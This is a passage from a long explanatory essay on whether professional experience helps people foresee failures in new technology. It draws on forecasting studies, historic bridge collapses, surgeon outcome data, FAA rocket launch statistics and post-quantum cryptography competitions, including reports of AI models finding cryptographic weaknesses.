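With only 30 developers, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit of experience. If the true correlation between experience and accuracy were 0.3, a study of this size would fail to detect it nearly two-thirds of the time. The flaws were also of well-known types in a finished program, so finding them required imagining what attackers might do, but not how a technology nobody has used might fail.

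Records from real projects suggest that the type of experience matters more than the amount. Researchers who compared code reviews that caught a security flaw with reviews that missed one were surprised to find that reviewers with more reviewing experience were more likely to miss it. One possible reason is that projects send harder changes to their most experienced reviewers. In the Chromium browser project, across 159,254 code reviews and 667 flaws discovered after release, files were less likely to contain such flaws if their reviewers had previously helped to review security fixes. Those reviewers had seen how earlier flaws worked, and a developer can work for years without seeing that.

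### Predicting results nobody has seen

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academic economists and psychologists to forecast the results of an experiment. Nearly 10,000 people recruited online had alternately pressed the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, each under one of 18 conditions. For example, some could earn a bonus for each 100 points, while others were told how well their peers had done. The academics saw the results for three conditions and forecast the average score in the other 15.

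The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the actual results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasts. But none of the usual signs of a good expert identified the better forecasters. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors. Academics with more citations did no better, nor did those who had worked on the topic or had run experiments with the same online workforce. Like Burgman's specialists, the academics had expected otherwise. They thought highly cited colleagues would be more accurate, and PhD students less accurate, than they turned out to be.

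Academics predicted the scores more accurately than undergraduates, business students and online workers did, but the other groups were just as good at ranking the conditions from least to most effective. Many of them had misjudged how fast people would press the keys in general, which made their predicted scores less accurate without affecting the ranking. Ranking may be the more useful skill for a reviewer who has to decide which of several safety measures to drop.

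A short forecasting test identified good forecasters better than credentials did. People who accurately predicted the result of one simple payment condition tended to predict the other conditions well, especially among the non-academics. An organisation could copy this by asking reviewers to predict the results of a few tests before it runs them.

DellaVigna and Pope warn that their task was artificial and that forecasters spent only a few minutes on it. Academics might do better with more time, or on questions that depend on detailed knowledge of institutions. In a later experiment, DellaVigna and Pope asked 70 behavioural experts to predict how the results would change with different participants or a different task. According to Chicago Booth, the experts' record was mixed at best.

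In a much larger follow-up, *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. Academics were slightly more accurate than other people, but expertise in a study's field again didn't help, and people who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

Other recent research is more favourable to expertise. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues (2023) asked teams of social scientists for monthly forecasts of trends such as political polarisation and life satisfaction. On average, the teams did no better than simple statistical models or the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public. But scientists with expertise in the subject of the forecast were more accurate. According to UCLA Anderson Review, accuracy was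 linked to having published on the topic, not to the scientists' confidence in their own expertise. This result may differ from DellaVigna and Vivalt's because belonging to a field is a much looser measure of expertise than having published on the exact topic.

*Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 127 professional economists and 6,200 German households predicted the results of an experiment on education policy. The economists were far more accurate. The sceptics expect a large gap like this between professionals and the public, and doubt only that it keeps growing with each decade of work.

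### How much of this concerns failure

Few of these tasks required foreseeing a failure. Burgman's specialists estimated facts, most of the medical evaluations tested knowledge or compliance with standards, and the notaries had both photographs in front of them. Only the developers had to work out how a system could go wrong. DellaVigna and Pope's academics did have to predict unknown results, but they predicted numbers rather than causes of failure.

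The sceptics' case is therefore strongest for judgments of how likely or how large something is, which include the political forecasts Philip Tetlock studied. Their case is weaker for listing failure modes, where the specialists who reviewed the telephone banking system clearly beat the students. Someone could easily be good at thinking of ways for a hydrogen ferry to fail and poor at estimating the chance of each.

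Restricted range could also hide a real benefit of experience, since DellaVigna and Pope's academics had all passed the same selection in training and hiring. This objection applies less to Papesh's study of notaries, which also tested students with no experience of the job.

The number of "first years" also varies by job. At Microsoft, code reviewers' comments became more useful mainly during their first year at the company. DellaVigna and Pope cite research in which schoolteachers improved steadily over their first few years, and the doctors who gave the most appropriate care had six to 15 years of experience. A manager who wants to set a minimum level of experience for reviewers would need to find out when improvement levels off in that job. For a technology that is only three years old, nobody may have reached that point yet.

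## The case that experience can mislead when the technology is new

Some researchers go further than the sceptics and think long experience can make people worse at foreseeing certain failures. Working on one design teaches people what to check and what they can safely ignore. If the design changes, something they have learned to ignore may start to matter.

London's Millennium Bridge is a mild example, because it didn't collapse. Footbridge designers knew that people marching in step could make a bridge bounce, so they checked for up-and-down movement. Walkers also push slightly sideways with each step, but this had never caused trouble on ordinary footbridges, and designers left it out of their calculations. When the long, shallow Millennium Bridge opened in June 2000, it began to sway. People fell into step to keep their balance, which made the swaying worse, and the bridge closed after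 three days.

Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian writing in American Scientist (2004), describes similar trouble the year before at the Passerelle Solférino, a footbridge in Paris. Beforehand, 150 people had danced on it to a beat chosen to reveal dangerous vibrations, but it still swayed the day it opened. Crowds had also made road bridges sway in Auckland in 1975 and San Francisco in 1987. Footbridge engineers generally treated those cases as anomalies.

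In each of these cases, success led designers to stop checking something that had never caused trouble. They then made their designs longer or lighter until a force that had been too small to notice began to matter.

A change in scale alone can make experience misleading. Suppose an engineer makes a steel column ten times as tall, wide and deep. It weighs 1,000 times as much, but its cross-section is only 100 times as large, so its own weight causes ten times as much stress. If the small column's weight used 3% of its strength, the large column's weight uses 30%. An engineer who had spent 30 years on small columns might never have needed to think about a column's own weight.

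### The bridge record

In 1977, the engineers Paul Sibly and Alastair Walker examined 143 structural accidents and found this pattern in a series of famous bridge collapses. Sean Brady, a forensic engineer, summarises their study in *The 30-year failure cycle*.

| Year | Bridge | Type | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, England | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | The girders buckled sideways, and the ties that were meant to strengthen them added to the load |
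| 1879 | Tay, Scotland | Truss | A gale blew down the highest spans |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Members in compression buckled |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, US | Suspension | Wind set the deck moving until it broke up |
| 1970 | Milford Haven, Wales, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Steel plates buckled because of slight distortions and stresses from welding |

Engineers had accepted each type of design before it failed. Sibly and Walker blamed "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour" rather than neglect of the accepted rules. Over the years, engineers had forgotten why the rules worked and at what point they would stop working.

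The Dee Bridge shows how a design's good record can also persuade a reviewer to approve it. According to American Scientist, the government inspector disliked the design but virtually admitted that he had passed the bridge because so many similar ones seemed to be working. The Tay Bridge fits the pattern less well, because none of its spans was longer than those engineers had already built elsewhere, and the head of the inquiry called it badly designed, badly built and badly maintained.

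The collapses came about 30 years apart. Sibly and Walker raised this pattern only as a point for discussion, suggesting that one generation of engineers might be failing to pass on its knowledge to the next. With 143 accidents to choose from, the regular spacing could easily be a coincidence.

Petroski nevertheless used the pattern to make a prediction. In 1993 he said the next major failure would most likely be of a cable-stayed bridge, in which cables run straight from the towers to the deck, and would come around 2000. The spans of these bridges had grown quickly, and their cables were vibrating unexpectedly in the wind. No such collapse had happened by 2004, and he argued that the two swaying footbridges had fulfilled the prediction instead. By the scoring used for Ruth and Owen's ferry warnings, that is one false alarm and one missed failure. But engineers had fitted dampers to many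 of the vibrating bridges, which may have prevented the failure he predicted. Writing for the American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC 2006), Petroski still considered cable-stayed bridges a likely candidate for the next failure, which he expected around 2030.

### Theodore Cooper and the Quebec Bridge

Theodore Cooper was one of North America's best-known bridge engineers when he became consulting engineer for a railway bridge over the St. Lawrence River. He had worked on the Eads Bridge in St. Louis and devised a standard way to calculate the loads that trains put on bridges. Even after the bridge over the St. Lawrence collapsed, the Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) concluded that his record justified his appointment and that others had been right to trust him.

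No engineer, including him, had experience with a bridge of this size. In 1900 he recommended lengthening the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet, which made it about 90 feet longer than the longest cantilever then standing. He also allowed higher stresses in the steel than past practice had established. The Royal Commission noted that engineers had no agreed method for designing compression members so large and had to rely on individual judgment.

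The designers also assumed too low a weight for the bridge and did not revise the figure as the design progressed. The steel that reached the site was heavier than they had expected. Engineers Ireland's *The Quebec Bridge collapse* puts the excess at 10%, while ENR, an American construction magazine, reports a weight increase of 18%. Both give a 7% increase in stress, which Cooper accepted. On 29 August 1907, compression members near one of the main piers buckled and the unfinished bridge fell, killing 75 of the 86 workers on it. The Commission blamed the design of those members, but found that the weight error alone would have been enough to condemn the bridge.

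Robert Douglas, the Canadian government's bridge engineer, had criticised the high stresses in July 1903. His superior, Collingwood Schreiber, sided with Cooper, and Douglas lost his authority over the project. Schreiber then proposed that another bridge engineer check the detailed drawings. Cooper protested, "This puts me in the position of a subordinate, which I cannot accept." He went to Ottawa to argue his case, and the government dropped the plan.

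Norman McLure, a young engineer on the site, noticed the final warning signs. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Québec Bridge Disaster*, he reported bent compression members to Cooper on 6 August and again on 12 August. Cooper asked how they had bent. After McLure found on 27 August that the bend had grown, Cooper telegraphed the contractor to put no more load on the bridge, but the contractor's chief engineer ignored the instruction.

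Cooper's experience seems to have given him too much confidence in an untested design. But his seniority may have done more harm, because it allowed him to refuse a second opinion. The collapse also resulted partly from a lack of experience. The Commission criticised the bridge company for not appointing an experienced bridge engineer as chief engineer. According to American Scientist, Cooper never visited the construction site, and the engineer who designed the failed members had no field experience. Money was also a factor, because the company could not afford to advance the design between 1900 and 1903, and in the rush that followed, everyone overlooked the need to recalculate the weight.

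### Leon Moisseiff and Tacoma Narrows

Leon Moisseiff had helped bring a new theory of suspension bridges to America. The Austrian engineer Josef Melan had realised that a bridge's deck and cables carry loads together (STRUCTURE magazine, 2022). The longer and heavier the bridge, the less it needs a *stiffening truss*, a deep framework that stops the deck from bending. Moisseiff applied the theory to the Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909. Other engineers then used less and less stiffening. By 1931 the George Washington Bridge in New York had almost none, but its deck was heavy enough to keep it steady.

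Moisseiff made the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, in Washington State, about as slender from the side as the George Washington Bridge, a shape he knew worked, but without the weight that had made it safe. The Tacoma deck weighed less than 6,000 pounds per foot, compared with 31,000 for the George Washington Bridge. The Tacoma bridge was also 72 times as long as it was wide, more than twice the George Washington Bridge's ratio.

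The Tacoma Narrows Bridge broke up in a 42-mile-per-hour wind in November 1940, four months after it opened. Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff investigated for the federal government and reported in *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941). They found the bridge much too flexible, according to the state transport department's page *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history* (WSDOT). The deck and its solid side girders had also acted like an aircraft wing, and engineers knew little about the forces this produced. But the investigators, including Othmar Ammann, who had designed the George Washington Bridge, judged that the design had followed the accepted practice of the day.

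Engineers had several warnings before the Tacoma bridge failed. Wind had destroyed three suspension bridges in Wheeling and near Niagara Falls, and engineers had documented these failures well. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, had studied earlier collapses and used trusses and diagonal cables to steady his decks. These methods worked so well that, according to Sibly and Walker, designers after 1900 probably no longer thought about the danger. In the 1930s, several new bridges moved in the wind, including the Golden Gate. Theodore Condron, an engineer who reviewed the Tacoma design for a federal lender, suggested widening the bridge but eventually deferred to Moisseiff.

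It is therefore hard to say whether Moisseiff had too much experience or too little. He had worked through decades in which engineers kept making bridges less stiff and nothing went wrong. An engineer from Roebling's time would have had less experience of modern bridges but more reason to worry about the wind. Experience covers only one career, so a practitioner who has seen no collapse in 30 years can underestimate a danger that last appeared 50 years ago.

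### Entrenchment in experiments

Erik Dane attributes such mistakes to *cognitive entrenchment*. People organise what they know about a subject into *schemas*, mental structures that link facts, especially causes and effects. In *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility* (2010), Dane defines entrenchment as high stability in these schemas, which can lead people to force new problems into old patterns. His argument is theoretical. He thinks people can avoid entrenchment, depending on their working environment and where they direct their attention.

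Experiments with chess players support part of this idea. In *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet gave players positions with two solutions, one well known and the other better but less familiar. The well-known solution prevented even experts from finding the better one and reduced their performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker.

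But the stronger the players were, the less the familiar solution misled them. This counts against the idea that entrenchment keeps growing with expertise. A beginner who had never seen the standard solution would not get stuck on it, but probably would not find the better one either. The players were also looking for a good move, which is different from looking for ways a design could fail.

A study of consumers suggests that prior knowledge can hinder learning when people don't realise it may be out of date. Larrick and Feiler report that Wood and Lynch (2002) gave people information about a new allergy medicine. Those who already knew a lot about the subject learned less than those who knew little, apparently because they assumed they had nothing to learn. But when something signalled that the medicine was new, the knowledgeable people paid close attention and learned more than the others.

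### How people read near misses

A long career also gives people more chances to take a risk and get away with it. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) studied what people conclude from a *near miss*, an event in which luck helped prevent a failure. Their participants included students as well as NASA employees and contractors.

In the first study, participants read one of three versions of a story about a space mission and rated its manager, whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and significantly lower after a failure. They were judging the manager by the result, even though only luck separated the near miss from the failure.

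Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. In one experiment, two groups read the same data about past failures, and one group also read about near misses. That group was more likely to choose the riskier option, because the danger felt smaller to them.

Surviving a risk is often only weak evidence of safety. Suppose an engineer thinks a worn part has either a 10% or a 30% chance of failing on each flight, and considers both equally likely, so her overall estimate is 20%. After three safe flights, the lower figure is about twice as likely as the higher one, and her estimate should fall only to about 16%. If inspectors find after every flight that a crack in the part has grown, her estimate should probably rise instead.

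The same mistake may occur outside the laboratory. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite field data in which people who had escaped flood damage by luck were more likely to let their insurance lapse. Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, space shuttles had returned safely with damaged seals. The bridges that moved in the wind before Tacoma Narrows were also near misses that engineers could have treated as a reason to go back to stiffer decks.

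None of this proves that the effect grows with experience, and some kinds of work may protect against it. *Interpreting Near Misses*, published by AIHA, an American association of workplace health specialists, says that safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely seeing near misses as warnings. So an organisation that wants a warning about a new system might do better to ask someone who investigates accidents than someone who has operated similar systems for decades without an accident.

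### Experts judging new ideas

Experience might also affect how reviewers treat new ideas. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested this by asking 142 researchers at an American medical school to evaluate 150 short proposals for research on endocrine disease, such as diabetes. Each researcher received 15 randomly chosen, anonymous proposals and scored their likely impact from 1 to 10.

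Boudreau's team measured how close each proposal was to an evaluator's own work by comparing the keywords librarians use to index medical research. They measured novelty by counting how many pairs of a proposal's keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Evaluators whose work was closest to a proposal scored it about 0.9 points lower than those whose work was furthest from it.

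The most novel proposals also scored lower than the least novel, by an estimated difference of about 2.7 points among the 689 evaluations with enough data for this analysis. Most of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth of proposals, while a little novelty raised scores.

These results don't support the claim that insiders resist new ideas. Boudreau and colleagues found no evidence that people close to a subject judged novel proposals more harshly than others did. The effect of closeness also didn't change with an evaluator's seniority or years since graduation.

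The study can't show which evaluators were right, because nobody knew how good the proposals really were. Boudreau's team think that people close to a subject gave lower scores because they noticed more faults. If so, the result suggests that relevant experience helps, at least in finding problems. The team also suspect that evaluators misunderstood the most novel proposals, but they could not rule out that those proposals were worse on average.

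The medical researchers may have been too hard on new ideas. Cooper and Moisseiff made almost the opposite mistake at Quebec and Tacoma Narrows, where they accepted new ideas too easily. A safety reviewer as suspicious of novelty as the researchers might delay a good bridge, but might also have stopped those two bridges.

### What famous failures leave out

The bridge cases are limited evidence because historians choose them because the bridges fell. Suppose famous engineers lead 180 record-breaking projects and less experienced engineers lead 20. If 5% of the famous engineers' projects fail and 15% of the others' do, the famous engineers will have nine failures and the others three. A book about those 12 failures would be mostly about famous engineers, although their projects failed at a third of the rate. Sibly and Walker's series has the same limitation, because it does not compare designers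 who failed with those who succeeded on similarly ambitious projects.

Beginners might also have done worse, since someone without Cooper's experience would have known even less about large compression members. McLure was young, but he spotted bends in steel already in place and did not predict them from the drawings. Douglas and Condron, who questioned the plans before construction, were experienced engineers. Both cases therefore support asking a second veteran more than asking a novice.

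New designs have often done well. After the Tay Bridge collapsed, John Fowler and Benjamin Baker built the Forth Bridge as a massive cantilever, a type that few engineers knew well, and it was an immediate success. In *Historic Bridge Failures and Caveats for Future Designs* (2012), Petroski argues that untried designs tend to succeed because their designers work cautiously from fundamentals, and that designers become less careful once a type has a good record.

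If he is right, experience is most likely to mislead when a technology is new but looks familiar. Certification bodies distinguish between types of new technology, and the most dangerous type for a veteran might then be an existing design pushed past its present limits. The allergy medicine study suggests a simple precaution, which is to give reviewers a list of every way in which the new design differs from those they know. At Tacoma Narrows, the list would have included the deck's weight, which was less than a fifth as much per foot as the George Washington Bridge's, but someone would still have had to realise that the weight mattered.

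## Whether the work gives feedback that teaches prediction

Nurses on newborn wards learned to spot infections early, but notaries who had compared photographs for decades were no better at it than students. One likely reason is that the nurses got better feedback. A nurse usually learns within days whether a baby was ill, while a notary who accepts an impostor's licence may never find out. If feedback explains the difference, each of the three views of experience could be right about some jobs, and it matters which of those jobs predicting failures in new technology most resembles.

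### Two conditions for trusting intuition

Daniel Kahneman built his career on experiments that exposed errors in intuitive judgment, while Gary Klein built his on studying people like the fire officers, whose judgment he admired. They expected to disagree about many things when they started a joint paper, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only where a job meets two conditions. Larrick and Feiler describe much the same view as the consensus among researchers since the 1990s.

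One condition is a regular environment, in which signs that a person could notice reliably indicate what happens next. There are very probably early signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but hardly any that a share price is about to fall, because traders would already have acted on them. An environment can be regular even when outcomes are uncertain, as in poker, where a good player loses many hands but makes money over time.

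The other condition is a chance to learn those signs through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Experienced firefighters have had that chance with ordinary houses. The physics is just as regular in a burning skyscraper whose structural supports have unexpectedly lost some of their heat shielding, but, as Kahneman and Klein point out, firefighters have not had the chance to learn the signs there.

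People can also get plenty of feedback and learn the wrong thing from it. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls a learning environment "kind" if its feedback is plentiful and accurate, and "wicked" if the feedback misleads. His best-known example is an early 20th-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue without washing his hands, so he was infecting the patients himself. Safety work has a milder version of this problem, because a warning like Ruth's about the ferry's valve can prevent the failure that would have tested it.

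In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence on expertise in different professions. He found real expertise among livestock judges, grain inspectors, astronomers, chess masters, insurance analysts and test pilots, and poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, college admissions officers and intelligence analysts. People did better when outcomes were predictable, feedback was good, and the thing they were judging didn't change. Of these groups, test pilots offer the most hope that experience carries over to new technology, because their job is to fly new aircraft. But a test pilot who misjudges how an aircraft will respond finds out in seconds, while someone who reviews the drawings may wait years to learn of a mistake.

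Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were skilled at some parts of their work but not others. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging whether customers' debts are correctly recorded but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is the rule in most professions. Professionals and the people who hire them have trouble seeing where the skill stops.

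Practitioners can't tell how well they predict from how confident they feel. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. People tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is poor. Five reports based on the same weak test could make a reviewer more confident than a single strong test would.

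Klein's experts seemed less prone to answering questions outside their field. Engineers and weather forecasters typically decline to do so, and a structural engineer knows that others understand a particular material better. That habit should protect a project when its technology is obviously unfamiliar, but less so when a new design looks like an old one, as the Tacoma Narrows Bridge did to Leon Moisseiff.

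### Weather, machines and untried safety measures

A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's weather meets both conditions. The atmosphere is regular enough over a day that forecasters can predict much of tomorrow's weather from today's pressure, wind and cloud. They get feedback every day, and it is reliable because their forecasts don't affect the weather. They are still better at routine predictions of temperature and rain than at predicting hail, which is rarer and gives them less practice.

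Maintaining a common machine comes fairly close to giving the feedback that teaches prediction. Suppose a mechanic looks after 40 lifts of the same model and visits each one monthly, which makes 480 visits a year. Worn bearings make a recognisable noise, and the same few parts fail repeatedly. If the mechanic decides that a noisy bearing will last and it seizes a week later, the building's manager will call. The opposite mistake is harder to discover, because a mechanic who replaces a bearing that would have lasted another five years won't find out unless someone takes the old one apart and inspects it. So mechanics probably learn to avoid missing failures better than they learn to avoid raising false alarms.

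Suppose an engineer has to judge whether a new system for detecting and venting hydrogen leaks will work on a ship. Hydrogen obeys physical laws, so a weak design must differ in some way from a strong one. The environment may therefore be regular, but nobody has a collection of such systems, some of which failed and some of which worked, from which to learn what the differences look like.

Lack of practice is an even bigger problem. Suppose the engineer reviews one new safety measure every two years for 30 years, each goes straight into service, and she hears about everything that happens to it. By the end, her 15 safety measures will have been in service for a combined 240 years. If each faces an emergency once in 20 years, they will have faced about 12, which gives her as many clear answers as a weather forecaster gets in a fortnight. If the measures work 90% of the time, she will have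 learned of about one failure, with roughly a 30% chance of having learned of none. That one failure may have involved fire doors, which would teach her little about hydrogen.

This is a strong argument against trusting a veteran's hunch about an untried safety measure, but not against trusting the veteran's calculations. Kahneman and Klein were writing about intuition, the judgments that come to mind without deliberate reasoning. An engineer can also calculate how fast hydrogen will spread through a compartment, or build a copy of the compartment and release hydrogen into it. That test supplies the missing feedback within an afternoon, at least for the leaks someone thought to test.

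The engineer may also have excellent intuition about the system's familiar parts, such as its valves, but none about its sensors. Like Klein's fire officers, she may at least notice when something fits no pattern she knows. A reviewer who says "I have never seen anything like this part" gives useful information, even if she can't say whether the part will fail.

### Whether failures teach more than successes

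If failures teach more than successes, someone who has lived through several might foresee the next one better than someone with a longer career and fewer failures. In *Failing to Learn* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai used the records of organisations that launch rockets into orbit, and found that these organisations learned more effectively from failures than from successes and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly.

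One plausible reason is that organisations work much harder to understand failures than successes. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, reports that after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a commission went through 30,000 documents and held more than 200 interviews within months. Nobody does that after a successful launch, although the rocket may have come close to failing.

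Individuals seem to learn differently. In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, Diwas KC, Bradley Staats and Francesca Gino studied heart surgeons who were learning a new way to bypass blocked arteries. The surgeons operated while the heart was beating, which takes more dexterity than the usual method of stopping it. The study used records of 6,516 of these operations, which 71 surgeons in Massachusetts performed between October 1999 and September 2009. It counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in hospital, which happened about 3% of the time.

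The researchers estimated how a patient's risk of death related to the surgeon's earlier successes and failures with the procedure, and to those of colleagues at the same hospital. They adjusted for the patient's age and illnesses, improvements over time, and fixed differences between surgeons and between hospitals. The table converts their estimates into changes in the odds of death.

| Earlier operations | Effect of one more | Effect of one standard deviation more |
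|---|---|---|
| Surgeon's own successes | 0.7% lower odds | 46% lower |
| Surgeon's own failures | 19% higher odds | 76% higher |
| Colleagues' successes | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Colleagues' failures | 3.5% lower odds | 37.5% lower |

Surgeons did worse after their own failures and better after their colleagues' failures. The result for colleagues' failures is less certain because it was statistically significant only at the 10% level.

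A single failure had a much larger effect than a single success, but successes were far more common. If a surgeon performs 100 of these operations and loses three patients, the 97 successes cut the next patient's odds of death by about half, and the three failures undo most of that reduction. The odds end up about 17% lower than at the start, which would lower a patient's risk from 3% to about 2.5%. When KC and colleagues ignored outcomes and counted only the number of operations, they found a similar drop in the odds, about 20% per 100 operations, again significant only at the 10% level.

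Failures did less harm to surgeons who had more past successes. According to estimates from one version of the analysis, a surgeon would start to benefit from failures after about 276 successes. The surgeons averaged only 92 operations each over the decade, so most probably never reached that point.

KC and colleagues explain the pattern by arguing that people tend to put their own failures down to bad luck or a difficult case, and other people's failures down to something those people did. A surgeon who blames luck has no reason to change anything, but a colleague who thinks the surgeon made a mistake will try to avoid making it too. The data don't record what the surgeons thought, so this explanation remains a guess. Other explanations are possible. For example, some surgeons may have started to receive sicker patients in ways the records didn't capture, which would raise deaths before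 and after any given date. The researchers found no link between a surgeon's past failures and the recorded risks of later patients, but they could not rule out a link with unrecorded risks.

Success can also change which cases people take on. *Learning from success and failure among skilled workers* (2016), a study of the early years of coronary stents in Florida, starts from the idea that doctors attempt harder cases after successes and easier ones after failures. If the Massachusetts surgeons did this too, a simple count of deaths would hide some of what they had learned.

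The results for rocket makers and surgeons are compatible. A hospital can learn from a death even if the surgeon responsible doesn't, because the other surgeons do. KC and colleagues also suggest that launch organisations may have fired managers after failures. If so, the organisations improved, but the managers who had failed were no longer there to be measured.

Both studies measured whether people and organisations went on to fail less often, and neither asked anyone to predict a failure. A surgeon can fail less often through better technique as well as better foresight. Still, the surgeons' results suggest asking reviewers what failures they have seen first-hand, including other people's. Seeing them first-hand may matter, because failures at other hospitals had no detectable effect on a surgeon's results.

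### First launches of new rockets

Rockets are one of the few technologies for which someone has counted the failures of new designs and sorted them by the maker's experience. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses commercial launches and needs to know how likely a new rocket is to fail before it has flown much. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005), which covers launches worldwide between 1980 and 2002, reports that the risk of failure on a new rocket's first two launches depended greatly on the developer's launch experience.

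A 2025 draft of the FAA's *Probability of Failure Analysis* gives a newer count. It covers the first two flights of new vehicles by new operators, sorted by whether the operator had ever built a rocket and whether the vehicle had a brand-new engine.

| Count | Group | Launches | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 guide | Makers with no earlier successful launch | 11 | 8 (73%) |
| 2005 guide | Experienced makers | 18 | 5 (28%) |
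| 2025 draft | Highest-risk group of new operators | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| 2025 draft | All other new operators | 53 | 9 (17%) |

In the older count, inexperienced makers failed more than two and a half times as often as experienced ones. If experience made no difference and launches were independent, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. But one maker could account for several launches, so they weren't fully independent, and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

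The newer count suggests that inexperience is most dangerous when combined with another factor, probably a new engine. The FAA does not say which operators were in the highest-risk group, but they are probably the developers it elsewhere calls "brand new", meaning those with no previous experience and a new engine. New operators as a whole failed in 19 of 67 launches, or 28%, the same rate as the experienced makers in the older count. This suggests that the size of the gap depends heavily on who is counted as inexperienced. It doesn't show that experience has stopped mattering, because the two counts may define failures and newcomers differently.

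The 2005 guide calls a developer "experienced" if it had already produced at least one rocket with an estimated failure rate of 33% or less, regardless of how many years it had worked. Defining experience by past success selects developers who were good to begin with, and this alone could produce a gap between experienced and new developers. Suppose half of all new developers fail on 20% of their launches, the other half fail on 80%, and none of them ever learns. Newcomers will fail 50% of the time. Among developers whose first launch succeeded, four in five will be the reliable kind, so the group will fail only 32% of the time on their next rocket.

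The counts also describe organisations, which have test stands, suppliers and written procedures as well as experienced people. An organisation can avoid rocket failures because its engineers foresaw the problems, because its welders are careful or because it chose a cautious design. The FAA notes that developers who prefer to fly early and learn from failures lose more of their first vehicles than those who try to remove every weakness beforehand. A company that flies early might foresee a failure but decide that a launch is the cheapest way to study it.

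So the launch record is good evidence for hiring an organisation that has made something similar work before, but weaker evidence about whose predictions to believe. The FAA advises counting experience only if it involved vehicles of similar scale and technology, so experience of launching rockets, for example, would not count towards building a vehicle that returns from orbit.

### Safety measures under open attack

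Cryptographers get more feedback than most people who design safety measures because they publish new encryption schemes and invite everyone to break them. In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a competition for schemes that could withstand quantum computers, which could in theory break much of the cryptography then in use. Rival teams spent years attacking one another's designs.

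Some of this feedback is very clear. *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that anyone can check a full break by running the attacker's code and seeing whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler attack, which only makes a scheme somewhat faster to break than it should be, is much harder to verify. No equivalent test can show that a scheme is secure. A scheme that has survived ten years of attacks may be secure, or it may not yet have faced an attacker able to break it.

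By 2023, nearly half of the 69 schemes in the competition's first round had proved weaker than their designers claimed, according to a count by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein. The designers were specialists who presumably expected their schemes to hold up. Expertise did help people find flaws, since other specialists found most of them, but it didn't make the designers reliable judges of their own work.

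Researchers broke two schemes late in the process, in 2022, using ordinary computers. Rainbow, a method for signing digital documents, was a finalist, and SIKE, a method for agreeing on secret keys, had just advanced to a further round of study. The attack on SIKE drew on pure mathematics from the 1990s that few cryptographers knew. More years of the usual cryptographic work might not have helped anyone predict it, but a reviewer from a neighbouring branch of mathematics might have foreseen the attack.

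AI models have since begun to find such flaws. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, another signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic's researchers had found the attack using Claude Mythos Preview, a version of the company's AI model Claude. They also found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use.

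In the next announcement, on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now used to protect the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. They pose no immediate threat to the public, according to the companies, and do not affect the standards from NIST's competition. Both companies still moved up their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

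The flaws were there all along in widely used systems that had presumably survived a great many attempts to break them. Cryptographers could fairly say that they rely on such attempts and never asked anyone to trust an expert's prediction. In the companies' words, "systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them." This evidence doesn't compare cryptographers with long and short careers, so it can't show whether the veterans were any worse at foreseeing the breaks. It does suggest that even in a field with unusually good feedback, the absence of a known failure can mislead everyone for years.

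The companies did not name the affected algorithms, and they are withholding their methods so that attackers can't use them. That is probably wise, but it leaves most cryptographers knowing that something failed without knowing how. The surgeons in Massachusetts seem to have improved after failures at their own hospital but not after failures elsewhere, perhaps because they could find out what had gone wrong only at their own. Nearly all cryptographers may likewise learn little from these failures until the details come out.

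## Whether experienced people can list the ways a system will fail

Engineers seldom rely on intuition alone to find failures. Analysts use fault trees and FMEAs to go through a system step by step, so someone who has never seen a design fail can still work out how it might. Even experienced people who use these methods leave out many possible failures. If everyone who followed the steps produced the same complete list, experience would hardly matter.

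### A fault tree and an FMEA for one alarm

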